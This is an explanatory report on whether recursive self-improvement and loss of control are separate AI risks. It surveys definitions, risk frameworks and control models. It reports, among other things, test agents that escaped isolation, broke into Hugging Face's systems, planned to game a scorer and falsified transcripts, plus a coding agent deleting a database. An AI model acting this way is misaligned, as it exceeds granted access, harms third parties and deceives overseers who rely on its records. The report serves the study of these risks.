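# Recursive self-improvement and loss of control: one AI risk or two?

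## Background: how AI systems are built and how their dangers are listed

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems design and build more capable successors, which then do the same. Loss of control means that people cannot reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Companies, governments and expert panels keep lists of the severe dangers they expect from AI, but they differ in how they classify these two. Some lists give each its own entry, alongside biological weapons and cyberattacks. Others include only one of them, or treat self-improvement as a way people might lose control. Judging between these approaches requires some knowledge of how developers build AI models and what the lists are used for.

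### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It is a very large network of simple processing units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit acts on the next. Developers show the network examples, and a training program, rather than a person, adjusts the weights when the network gets something wrong. The trained weights hold what the model has learned, but even its developers understand them poorly, so they find out what the model can do mainly by testing it. All of this takes computing power, or "compute", which means specialised chips and the software and data centres that run them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

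Until about 2023, people did all of this work. Since then, they have handed a growing share to AI agents. An agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser, a memory and a computer to run programs on, that let it pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, divides model development into engineering (writing code, setting up the machines, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting them, deciding what to try next). Agents have made a lot of progress in carrying out both kinds of task, but they are much weaker at choosing which tasks are worth doing.

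Work on a model begins with ideas, such as a change to the network's design or a new way of training it, and most of these still come from people. OpenAI asked its researchers where the core ideas behind two recent models came from. Those who worked on the main training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, credited all of them to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited Codex with key insights, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). In tests by outsiders, agents also do poorly at coming up with new ideas. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked frontier models to invent a training technique as good as a recently published human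 one that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* describes a comparison of 936 studies by AI agents with recent human papers. A new method, concept or problem appeared in 89% of the human papers and 20% of the agents' studies, though the agents' experiments were more rigorous.

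Agents now do much of the work of turning an idea into a working program. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Engineers now direct and review the work, and an automated Claude reviewer also checks each proposed change for bugs. The November 2026 edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents finish a task on their own, and puts their success rate at only 25% for tasks that involved writing the software that runs finished models for users. Anthropic's figure includes code that Claude wrote under an engineer's close direction, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

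Developers test most changes on small models before using them on a large one, and an agent can now do much of this testing. The researcher Andrej Karpathy had built a small chatbot and spent months cutting its training time to just over two hours. In March 2026 he gave the job to an agent, which cut the time to one hour and 39 minutes in about a week. The Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* reports that the improvements were ordinary, such as better starting values for the training run, but that Karpathy had missed them. He had also set the agent's goal, and progress towards a faster training run is unusually easy to measure. Experiments with a less obvious measure of success need more human work. Even the more routine work of interpreting results is some way from being automated. Agents at OpenAI completed 58% of analysis tasks by themselves, according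 to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

Meanwhile other teams prepare the training data. They collect text, images and audio, throw out duplicates and harmful material, and put the rest into a form the network can learn from. People have done much of the labelling by hand. Models now generate some of the data for later models, and Owen and Bye say AI can already create datasets. Other parts of the job will probably stay with people for longer. The Hindustan Times article gives the example of negotiating for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has yet digitised.

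A large training run has two phases. In pre-training, the network learns broad knowledge from billions or trillions of examples, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In post-training, developers refine the network, for example by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. AI agents have become useful for monitoring these runs. OpenAI estimates that they succeed 79% of the time at monitoring a run and 35% of the time at launching one. OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), adds that people still decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

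Before release, developers evaluate the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages. During research, the model runs only in sealed-off test environments; during internal deployment, OpenAI's employees use it for practical work; during external deployment, customers get it. A model must pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next, and in 2026 OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet the company's standards. OpenAI also looks for holes in the test environment by having teams of its strongest models, working as agents, try to break out of it. Internal deployment matters for self-improvement because a model at that stage can already be working on its successor while people outside the company know little or nothing about it.

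Evaluators examine both what a model can do and what it tends to do. Alignment is a model's tendency to use its abilities in line with what people intend. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers or users intend, which can happen without malice on anyone's part. In July 2026, unreleased AI from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without a person directing the attack. In the Harvard Gazette interview *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*, the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain said of the incident that systems trained to stay within certain bounds had exceeded them in surprising ways, particularly when given impossible problems.

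### What a list of AI threats is for

Most leading developers have a safety framework, a set of published rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from their models. According to the International AI Safety Report, twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. The rules usually require the developer to add certain protections if a model reaches a certain level of ability. Each framework therefore needs a list, drawn up beforehand, of the abilities to watch.

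Developers use a list of dangers first of all to decide what to test. In 2025 OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* set out five conditions that a risk has to meet before the company tracks it. The risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (AI adds a danger that did not already exist), and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Measurability is a practical requirement, since nobody can test for a danger they cannot measure. It also favors listing abilities, such as finding flaws in software, over states of the world that have never occurred, because abilities are far easier to measure in advance.

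Lists of dangers also affect when a company should add safeguards or stop. In September 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra could find unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. *Path to Astra* explains that this put the model over OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, so it needed stronger safeguards. A written list also lets outsiders hold a company to its word. After the Hugging Face break-in, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models...* (Nolan, 2026) reported experts' view that the models might have entered a risk category for which OpenAI's own policy was supposed to require a halt. The lists are also still changing, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that by August the company was rewriting the policy.

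Whether a company lists self-improvement and loss of control as one risk or two matters in practice because it affects who is responsible for each. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is meant to meet legal duties, including those under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, and records how the company assesses and reduces the risks in each category. Once a danger has its own entry in such a document, regulators can ask about it by name. A danger included under another entry may still get attention, but it is easier for everyone to assume that another team is handling it.

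### Misuses, abilities and outcomes

Lists of AI dangers usually include biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control and self-improvement. These items differ in kind, like the entries in a fire brigade's list of "arson, petrol, collapse of the building". All three are worth the brigade's attention, but arson is something a person does, petrol makes many fires worse, and a collapse is how some fires end.

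Biological and chemical weapons are the clearest case of misuse. In this entry, a person wants to do harm and an AI system makes it easier, for example by supplying laboratory instructions. The International AI Safety Report puts these weapons under "malicious use", together with cyberattacks and manipulation.

Self-improvement is an ability, and the term doesn't specify who might be harmed or how. A model that can do AI research might help to cure diseases or make other models safer. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a paper on how large companies respond to AI risks, defines a group of "dangerous capabilities" that includes AI development, deception and cyber-offence. Under its definition, any of these capabilities could lead to mass harm through malicious people, misaligned AI or a plain failure of the system. An ability is therefore only the start of a risk pathway, the chain of events that leads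 from a source of danger to a harm.

The term "loss of control" describes an outcome without specifying its cause. The International AI Safety Report lists it under "malfunctions", next to ordinary unreliability, which suggests that it results from a system malfunctioning. But the report's glossary also includes a "passive" form, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control, even if no single system malfunctions.

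Some entries describe different kinds of risk depending on the case. A cyberattack is a misuse if a criminal gang orders it. Nobody ordered the one at Hugging Face, so there the same entry describes something closer to a malfunction. Other lists mix the kinds openly. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) evaluates models in five areas: cyber offence, persuasion and manipulation, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and development, and self-replication. Its 2025 version also covered biological and chemical risks and collusion. The entry "uncontrolled AI research and development" combines an ability with the absence of control, which settles by definition a question that others treat as open.

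Mixing kinds of entry does little harm in a checklist, where overlap may even be useful, but it causes errors when people count risks. Suppose an AI system becomes able to do AI research and builds a successor whose aims nobody has properly checked, and the successor then resists attempts to shut it down. One list might record this as self-improvement, another as loss of control, and a list with both entries might count a single chain of events as two risks. People can also count too few risks. If self-improvement can do serious damage while people remain firmly in charge, a list that mentions only loss of control will miss it.

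Published documents support reading self-improvement as a danger of its own, as a cause of loss of control, or as something that makes every other AI risk worse. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives self-improvement its own category, alongside weapons and hacking, but the danger it attaches to that category is new difficulty for human control. Anthropic's article says full self-improvement might raise the risk of people losing control, because the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as they build their successors. Amazon's safety framework, quoted in *Unmitigated?*, warns that automated AI research could speed up the development of models that pose greater biological, chemical and cyber risks. Transformer's 2025 article *When AI starts writing itself* argues that a sudden burst of progress would shorten the time available to deal with every other AI risk, including job losses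 and authoritarian misuse.

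## What recursive self-improvement means

I. J. Good, a British statistician who worked with Alan Turing as a codebreaker during the Second World War, described recursive self-improvement several times before the phrase existed. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture for IBM, Good (1959) predicted that people would one day use a good enough machine to design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, and machines would take over all the problems of science and technology. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) listed the steps: people would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, educate it, teach it how it was built, and then ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. By "explosive" he meant far faster than progress had ever been in any science. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

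Most writers quote a later version, from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which they usually date to 1965. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than any engineer and could design machines better than itself. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave people far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people needed to make.

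Good's definition does not justify the word "unquestionably." It guarantees a machine that is better than people at designing machines, but not that each new machine will be enough of an advance to keep the process going, because the next improvement might be much harder to find than the last. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers named the missing premise the "proportionality thesis": increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) includes the thesis in a dated collection of quotations from Good to the present. Whether the thesis holds is a question for models of growth, but the definition leaves room for someone to accept that machines will design better machines and still doubt that an intelligence explosion will follow.

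### Good's proviso, and how later writers joined improvement to control

Good's claim about the last invention held only if the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He expected the explosion either way, but people could then stop inventing and let the machines do it for them only if this condition was met. So in Good's argument, machines might improve explosively with or without human control. He had made the same distinction in 1959, when he wrote that the explosion might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people.

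The proviso is also odd because Good expected people to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself. It would therefore have to be cooperative before anyone knew how to make it cooperative, and nothing in the argument about design ability implies that it would be.

Writers often leave the condition out, as the filmmaker James Barrat complains in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his book *Our Final Invention*. Cunningham's collection ends the quotation just before it, while Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, the essay that popularised the idea of the singularity, keeps it in. Barrat also reports that Good changed his mind about control. The 1965 paper opened by saying that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In a 1998 biographical note, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival"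 should read "extinction". His reason was that international competition would keep people from preventing a takeover by the machines, rather than anything about how machines improve one another.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, brought the phrase "recursive self-improvement" into use. In 2007 he described a "seed AI", designed to understand and modify itself. Unlike Good's machine, which mainly builds other machines, Yudkowsky's rewrites its own workings. In *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008), he argued that a process able to improve other processes should either flatline or "FOOM", his word for runaway growth, once it is turned on itself. He thought anything resembling the pace of human progress was extremely unlikely.

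That expectation of speed linked self-improvement to loss of control. If an AI system goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a very short time, people can't notice and correct flaws in its goals before it is too late, so the outcome depends on the goals it had at the start. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom made the connection familiar in *Superintelligence* (2014), where an early AI designs an improved version of itself and the process continues until it reaches "radical superintelligence". Much of the book is about how to control the result. The argument depends on two assumptions that aren't in Good's definition: that the improvement is fast, and that people can't easily change a system's goals afterwards. If each generation took years, people would have time to examine one before it built the next.

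### Four things that people call self-improvement

Today the term "recursive self-improvement" covers at least four activities. They differ in what they improve, who makes the decisions, and whether the result improves the system that did the work.

| Activity | What improves | Who decides | Does the result feed back into the improver? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted research | The next model and the tools for building it | People | Yes, once people have trained the next model and begun to work with it |
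| Directed research tasks | A method, a program or a small test model | People choose the problem and the measure of success; AI chooses the experiments | Only if people build the result into a later model |
| Autonomous successor design | A new, more capable model | AI | Yes, because the successor takes over the work |
| Self-evolution | An agent's own memory, tools, instructions or weights | The agent, within limits its operator sets | Yes, immediately, in the same agent |

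Assisted research is the oldest of these. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Mint in September 2026 that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. In one case that Anthropic describes, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines, and Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. Such work helps produce a better Claude, so there is a loop, but people make decisions at every stage. An engineer decided that the crash needed fixing, and other people decide what the next model will be.

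In directed research tasks, people set the goal and AI does the research. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, AI agents worked on an open question in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them with experiments they designed themselves, and shared their findings. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work.

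That is impressive research, but the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, so it did not improve Claude, the model the agents run on. @IT, a Japanese technology site, declines to call the experiment full recursive self-improvement for a related reason: the agents had not redesigned a frontier model's architecture, training objective or training system. OpenAI's automated "research intern" belongs in the same group. Mint reports that OpenAI defines it as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

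Autonomous successor design removes human direction too. The Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark calls it "no-human-involved AI R&D". Clark (2026) gives it a better than 60% chance of happening by the end of 2028 in his newsletter, *Import AI 455*. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he describes it as telling a system to make a better version of itself and having it do so completely autonomously. His estimate is a personal forecast and covers only one step. A system might build a better model that then can't produce a better successor. For the process to be recursive, the second version has to produce a third, and so on, which is how the Hindustan Times article describes the loop.

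A small trial by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer helps to separate autonomy from improvement. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) recounts how he, as an ordinary user, asked an AI system to train as large a language model from scratch as it could. The system did so with no further help. When he asked for improvements, it tried and evaluated many of them, apparently with some success. So an AI system can already carry out many of the steps by itself. The new model was still far weaker than the one that built it, as expected given how little computing power a single user gets. The trial can't show whether a system with a frontier company's resources could build something better than itself.

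Self-evolution means that an AI agent changes its own memory, tools, instructions or weights as it works. For example, an agent might write a note each time it fails at a task and read its notes before the next attempt. After a month it may be noticeably better at its job, though nobody has trained a new model. In the technical survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) distinguish agents of this kind, which adapt through tools, memory and feedback from their surroundings, from models that improve their internal abilities. These models gather or generate their own training data, select the best of it and update their weights. An agent that updated its weights on the job would fit both descriptions.

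Yang and colleagues count a model's improvement as *self*-improvement if it is autonomous, meaning that the process runs without continuing human labelling or correction, and continuous, meaning that each round builds on the results of earlier ones. Other models may teach the model or check its answers, and people may set up the process, provided that it then runs automatically. These conditions strictly limit day-to-day supervision but require little of the improvement itself. A model that kept getting slightly better at arithmetic by practising on its own problems would meet them, though nobody would call it the start of an intelligence explosion.

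In his 1962 essay, Good already distinguished between a machine changing itself and building a replacement. He worried that a "selfish" machine might not wish to replace itself by designing a much better one, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. The worry is still sensible, because a system that designs a successor may fail to pass on its aims, a problem that an agent adding to its notes does not face in the same way.

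### Strict and loose uses

In a June 2026 article, Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" strictly, to mean an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and adds that "we are not there yet". It distinguishes this from a future in which AI does most of the development work while people still choose research directions and judge the results.

Three months later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that recursive self-improvement was already "starting to happen" across the industry, though not in fully autonomous form, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. AI had become more capable over the summer, but much of the difference between the two statements is in the wording. Amodei was using the term for an acceleration that he attributed mainly to AI's growing ability to develop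 the next generation of AI. Elon Musk described his company's Grok models similarly in March 2026, saying that each model "is built by the one before it" but that the process was not yet fully automated.

Clark (2026), who co-wrote the June article, separates the two meanings more clearly in *Import AI 460*. He calls the autonomous design of a successor "maximalist" recursive self-improvement and a compounding speed-up in a laboratory's productivity "prosaic". He thinks the prosaic kind has begun at Anthropic, though he calls the evidence suggestive rather than conclusive. He also thinks nobody can rule out the maximalist kind.

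Without such labels, the two are easy to confuse. In November 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that its models might be improving twice as fast as in 2024 and 2025. Woodhouse concluded in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* that the company had "largely met its own definition" of recursive self-improvement. It had not met the June definition, because a doubled pace does not show who is designing the models. Anthropic's test based on speed is a separate threshold in its safety framework, for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

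*Iron Makes Iron*, a Hyperdimensional essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, makes the opposite complaint, that fear of the strict kind is spreading to the loose kind. It distinguishes "weak" from "strong" recursion and points out that people have long used AI to improve AI. It agrees that letting AI control the development of its successors, with little or no practical human oversight, would be a bad idea, but describes this as a relatively narrow risk and raises concerns about policies that treat all AI-assisted research as suspect.

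The loose use of the term has some merit, because a laboratory whose tools keep making it faster has a real feedback loop that affects everyone else, whether or not a person still picks the experiments. But the loose use is too broad to mark the point at which people stop making the decisions, which matters most for how self-improvement relates to control.

### Hard cases

Even the strict definition leaves some cases unclear. In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group at an event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, to decide under what conditions it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement. The group soon found that it had to define the term. One unclear case was a process in which people are still needed for some steps, but AI handles the rest and the whole process goes much faster. Conitzer remarks that this already seems true today. This case counts as recursive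 self-improvement only in Clark's prosaic sense.

If AI instead does all the work and people only supply more hardware, the process should still count as recursive self-improvement. Like a power company, these people have no say in what the next model will be like. The wording of Anthropic's article supports this reading, since Anthropic expects AI to reach full autonomy only "given enough compute", which someone has to provide. The suppliers do keep an important power, because they could halt the process by withholding hardware.

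The hardest case is when people approve each step but no longer understand what they are approving. Conitzer worries that they will let the process continue because the AI argues that it is safe, and he compares them to a judge deciding on bail who sees that an opaque program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a fairly simple program on a familiar question, people will find it much harder to overrule a superhuman system about an even more capable one. Reviewers still share in the design if they could find a fault for themselves and refuse approval because of it. Otherwise, the AI is designing its successor autonomously, even with their formal approval. Many real arrangements will fall somewhere in between, with reviewers who understand some changes and approve others without understanding them.

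These cases suggest that recursive self-improvement, in the strict sense, requires feedback and autonomy but not speed. A system that designs excellent models but never benefits from them lacks feedback, so it only automates engineering. A system without autonomy only speeds up what laboratories have always done. A series of models that each took five years to design the next would still be improving recursively, and a company can speed up for other reasons, such as buying more chips.

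The term also doesn't specify how far the process goes. Conitzer says it might fizzle out. If it doesn't, he sees three levels of outcome: a much stronger version of today's AI that stays mostly in the digital world, AI that acts on the physical world directly by running factories and robots, and AI that understands the world in ways people cannot follow. He thinks members of the working group had different levels in mind, which would explain why their conditions ranged from fixing software vulnerabilities to preventing the AI from taking over most of the universe with space probes.

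From here on, this report uses "recursive self-improvement" in the strict sense, in which AI improves AI and people no longer make the design decisions in any meaningful way, whether the process is fast or slow. "Automated AI research" is broader and means AI doing the work of researchers and engineers, with or without human direction. "Self-evolution" means an agent changing itself while it works.

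None of the definitions from Anthropic, Conitzer, Yang and colleagues, or Cunningham's collection mentions misalignment. The closest is Vernor Vinge's forecast, in Cunningham's collection, that the human era will end, but the quotation doesn't mention what the machines would be pursuing. A model that did exactly what its developers wanted could still design its own successor if they asked it to, and they might keep the power to switch it off. The reviewers who sign what they can't understand have less control, because they have already lost much of their ability to direct the process, though they may still be able to stop it.

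## What loss of control means

Loss of control describes the relation between people and an AI system, so no test of the AI alone can establish it. Reviewers who can't follow the changes they approve have less control than reviewers who can, even when the AI system is the same. A developer can measure a model's skill at hacking or AI research by giving it tasks, but judging whether people control the model also requires knowing what it has access to, who is watching it, and whether they would notice a problem in time to stop it. An unmonitored weak model with the passwords to a power grid may be further out of control than a strong model isolated from outside systems.

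### Control as a loop

Engineers in safety-critical industries have analysed control in this way for decades. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies one of their methods to AI. STAMP is a general model of how accidents happen, and STPA is its procedure for finding hazards. The model has a controller, such as the staff who run an AI service, and a controlled process, which contains the AI. The controller acts on the process through actuators, such as an off switch, and learns about it through sensors, such as activity logs. The system has to stay within limits called safety constraints, and if it goes outside them, the controller has lost control.

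This loop can fail in any of its parts. A controller might fail to act when it should, act when it shouldn't, act at the wrong time, or continue an action for too long or too short a time. Pressing an off switch an hour late may be no better than having a broken switch, and Barrett and colleagues expect timing to be especially difficult because AI can work much faster than people. Misalignment is one of several causes of failure. In one of their examples, an AI system has different goals from those its designers intended, and obeys a command to stop only when stopping doesn't interfere with its own goals. In others, regulators haven't set adequate limits, or people depend on the system too heavily to turn it off.

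Most writers treat loss of control as a hazardous state that can exist before any harm occurs, like driving on an empty road with failed brakes. Barrett and colleagues also cite a less common view, that losing control of an AI is itself a psychological harm, whatever follows. If loss of control is a hazardous state, the damage that follows will often belong under another entry in a list of dangers, such as cyberattacks.

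Barrett and colleagues worked out the details only for the simple case of people overseeing an AI system in operation. They have not yet covered groups of interacting agents or systems that recursively self-improve. Recursive self-improvement is hard to cover because an AI that designs its successor is both part of the controller and part of what people are trying to control.

### Degrees of loss

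*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, defines loss of control as a hypothetical state in which an AI system has diverged so far from its authorised constraints that the human operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse unintended outcomes. This definition excludes an agent that misbehaves until its operator switches it off. It also excludes a system that behaves perfectly but that nobody could stop if it misbehaved, although people have lost control of that system in the broader sense. The institute also proposes warning levels from 0, normal operation, to 5, at which corrective measures no longer work. It tracks seven kinds of warning sign, including deception and the unauthorised acquisition of resources. Self-improvement comes up under "model and behavior drift", the gradual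 weakening of a system's alignment while it is in use.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, divides the subject by degree. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) distinguish three:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

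Where a loss-of-control event ranks depends on its severity (how many people it affects, and how badly) and its persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt once it has begun).

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works on future AI to find the boundaries of loss of control. They kept passages that explained in detail how an AI system could bring about some outcome and that fitted at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. This gave them 40 scenarios. They dropped the 28 whose economic cost they couldn't estimate, leaving 12. Four of these end in human extinction. The other eight, which include engineered pandemics, a war and failures of critical infrastructure, all count as bounded. In one, an AI locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow drastically. People eventually take the systems offline, though the AI resists and recovery is slow.

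The 12 scenarios cost between $30 billion and $550 trillion. Stix and colleagues plot them on a logarithmic scale, where a cost of *x* dollars scores 100 × log₁₀(*x*) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴). They draw the line between deviation and bounded loss at about $1.4 billion, which scores 62. This is the $1 billion threshold, adjusted for inflation, at which a 2011 US government risk assessment treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event. Since all 12 scenarios lie above the line, they conclude that today's failures are deviations and shouldn't count as loss of control. Their examples of such failures include a coding agent that wiped a company's database after being told to change nothing, and OpenAI's Operator agent, which bought something when the user had only asked it to find the cheapest option.

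The plot makes that conclusion look stronger than it is. People who write about future AI catastrophes naturally describe expensive events, so we should expect inexpensive ones to be missing. Stix and colleagues also had too little information to estimate persistence separately, so they used the same dollar figure for both axes, which puts every scenario on the diagonal. The plot therefore cannot show a failure that does little damage but is very hard to stop, or a terrible one that ends quickly. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that cost may be an imperfect measure and that their boundaries are inexact. Their three degrees are still useful as vocabulary, particularly because other definitions differ on whether people must be unable to regain control. The International AI Safety Report requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control", whereas some legal definitions could cover an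 agent that merely cheats on a test.

### Sudden and gradual loss

People might lose control in an afternoon or over decades. Barrett and colleagues call an open, rapid takeover "decisive" loss of control. In "accumulative" loss, threats and weaknesses build up until some event triggers the loss. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues think a gradual loss is more likely, as AI systems gain influence over social and economic decisions. Stix and colleagues call this a "creeping problem", because it may be hard to say when people lose control, especially in advance. Even so, they left the gradual disempowerment of humanity out of their review because it was too uncertain for their method, so their 12 scenarios are a poor guide to how common slow losses might be.

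An AI system might evade control, or people might hand control over or stop checking. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call the first loss of control *of* AI and the second loss of control *to* AI, and find both kinds of loss in the history of the Soviet Union. Citizens gradually ceded property and free speech to the party. The political system then developed behaviour that nobody fully controlled, and its leaders maintained it mainly for its own sake. Their examples of AI evading control include bypassing security measures and carrying out automated research without authorisation. Either kind of loss can be fast or slow. A government could hand over a weapons system overnight, and an AI could spend years quietly extending its access.

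The two routes can also combine. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes a "state of vulnerability", in which a single failure could cause a bounded or strict loss of control. Developers might create this state by giving capable systems broad access to sensitive places, or the systems might extend their own access by exploiting weaknesses. Either misalignment or an ordinary malfunction could then cause the loss.

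### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit flaws in software. The test asks an agent to break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran the agents in isolated virtual computers. It left off many of the safeguards that its customers' models have, to measure the models' full abilities. Most of the trouble came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, played a smaller part.

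Some of the tasks were impossible. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they improvised a message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among these 198. The research organisation METR investigated with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents were on the board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

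In its first notice about the incident, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had gone to Hugging Face for test solutions. METR found instead that they attacked it mainly to learn more about the scoring program. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks, but they expected the program to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check, so the agents didn't need the attack even to cheat. METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, which were so long that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. They describe these AI agents as often unreliable.

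The dates in OpenAI's and METR's accounts show how far people's responses lagged behind the agents.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–26 | Left notes for one another during training and reached the internet | An OpenAI team saw examples of both in late May |
| June 26–27 | Gained administrator access to an internal software service | A security alert led staff to the message board, but they let the test continue |
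| July 4–7 | Used the service so heavily that it failed | Staff took it offline, made repairs and resumed testing |
| July 8–13 | Set up a new message board, reached the internet again and entered Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off access |
| July 16–17 | Continued to probe OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face announced the break-in; OpenAI contacted it as a customer, unaware of its own role |
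| July 19–21 | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to stop the tests, trace the break-in to its agents and announce it |

OpenAI took nine days to discover that its agents had entered Hugging Face's servers, and by then ten weeks had passed since the first note on the message board. Staff had seen parts of the activity for much of that time, but the leaders who handled the July 5 response didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, if it had covered these tests.

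The agents had also begun to interfere with the evidence. METR found false records of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts. These were small trials meant to fool the automated scorer, and METR saw no sign that the agents wanted to deceive people. But investigators would use the same transcripts, so in Barrett and colleagues' terms the agents were tampering with a sensor.

At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). At OpenAI, they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. Hugging Face then rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced credentials, according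 to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

OpenAI's recovery took longer. In the first hours of July 20, its responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, then rebuilt the cluster. According to the company's technical report, which lists these steps, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on July 25. Four days later it shut down another version from the same family that it had initially missed. People regained control of the machines, but they couldn't undo the copying of private data, some of which an agent had placed in a public dataset.

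The incident was a deviation in severity, since nothing in the published accounts suggests damage anywhere near $1.4 billion. Its persistence is harder to place. Stix and colleagues say that people can stop a deviation at little or no cost, but OpenAI had to rebuild infrastructure and delay its most important training runs, and the agents had a new message board within days of the first clean-up. The Apollo plot can't show this combination of low damage and fairly high persistence. "Deviation" is still the better label, because shutting the agents down worked once OpenAI tried it. For the same reason, the incident doesn't meet the Institute for Security and Technology's definition. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot" and says that more capable models could allow "real loss of control".

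The case involved both routes to loss of control. The agents evaded their restrictions, and staff who could have stopped the test on June 27 decided not to. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said their models also hacked real systems during testing. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR counted 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

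### The September incident

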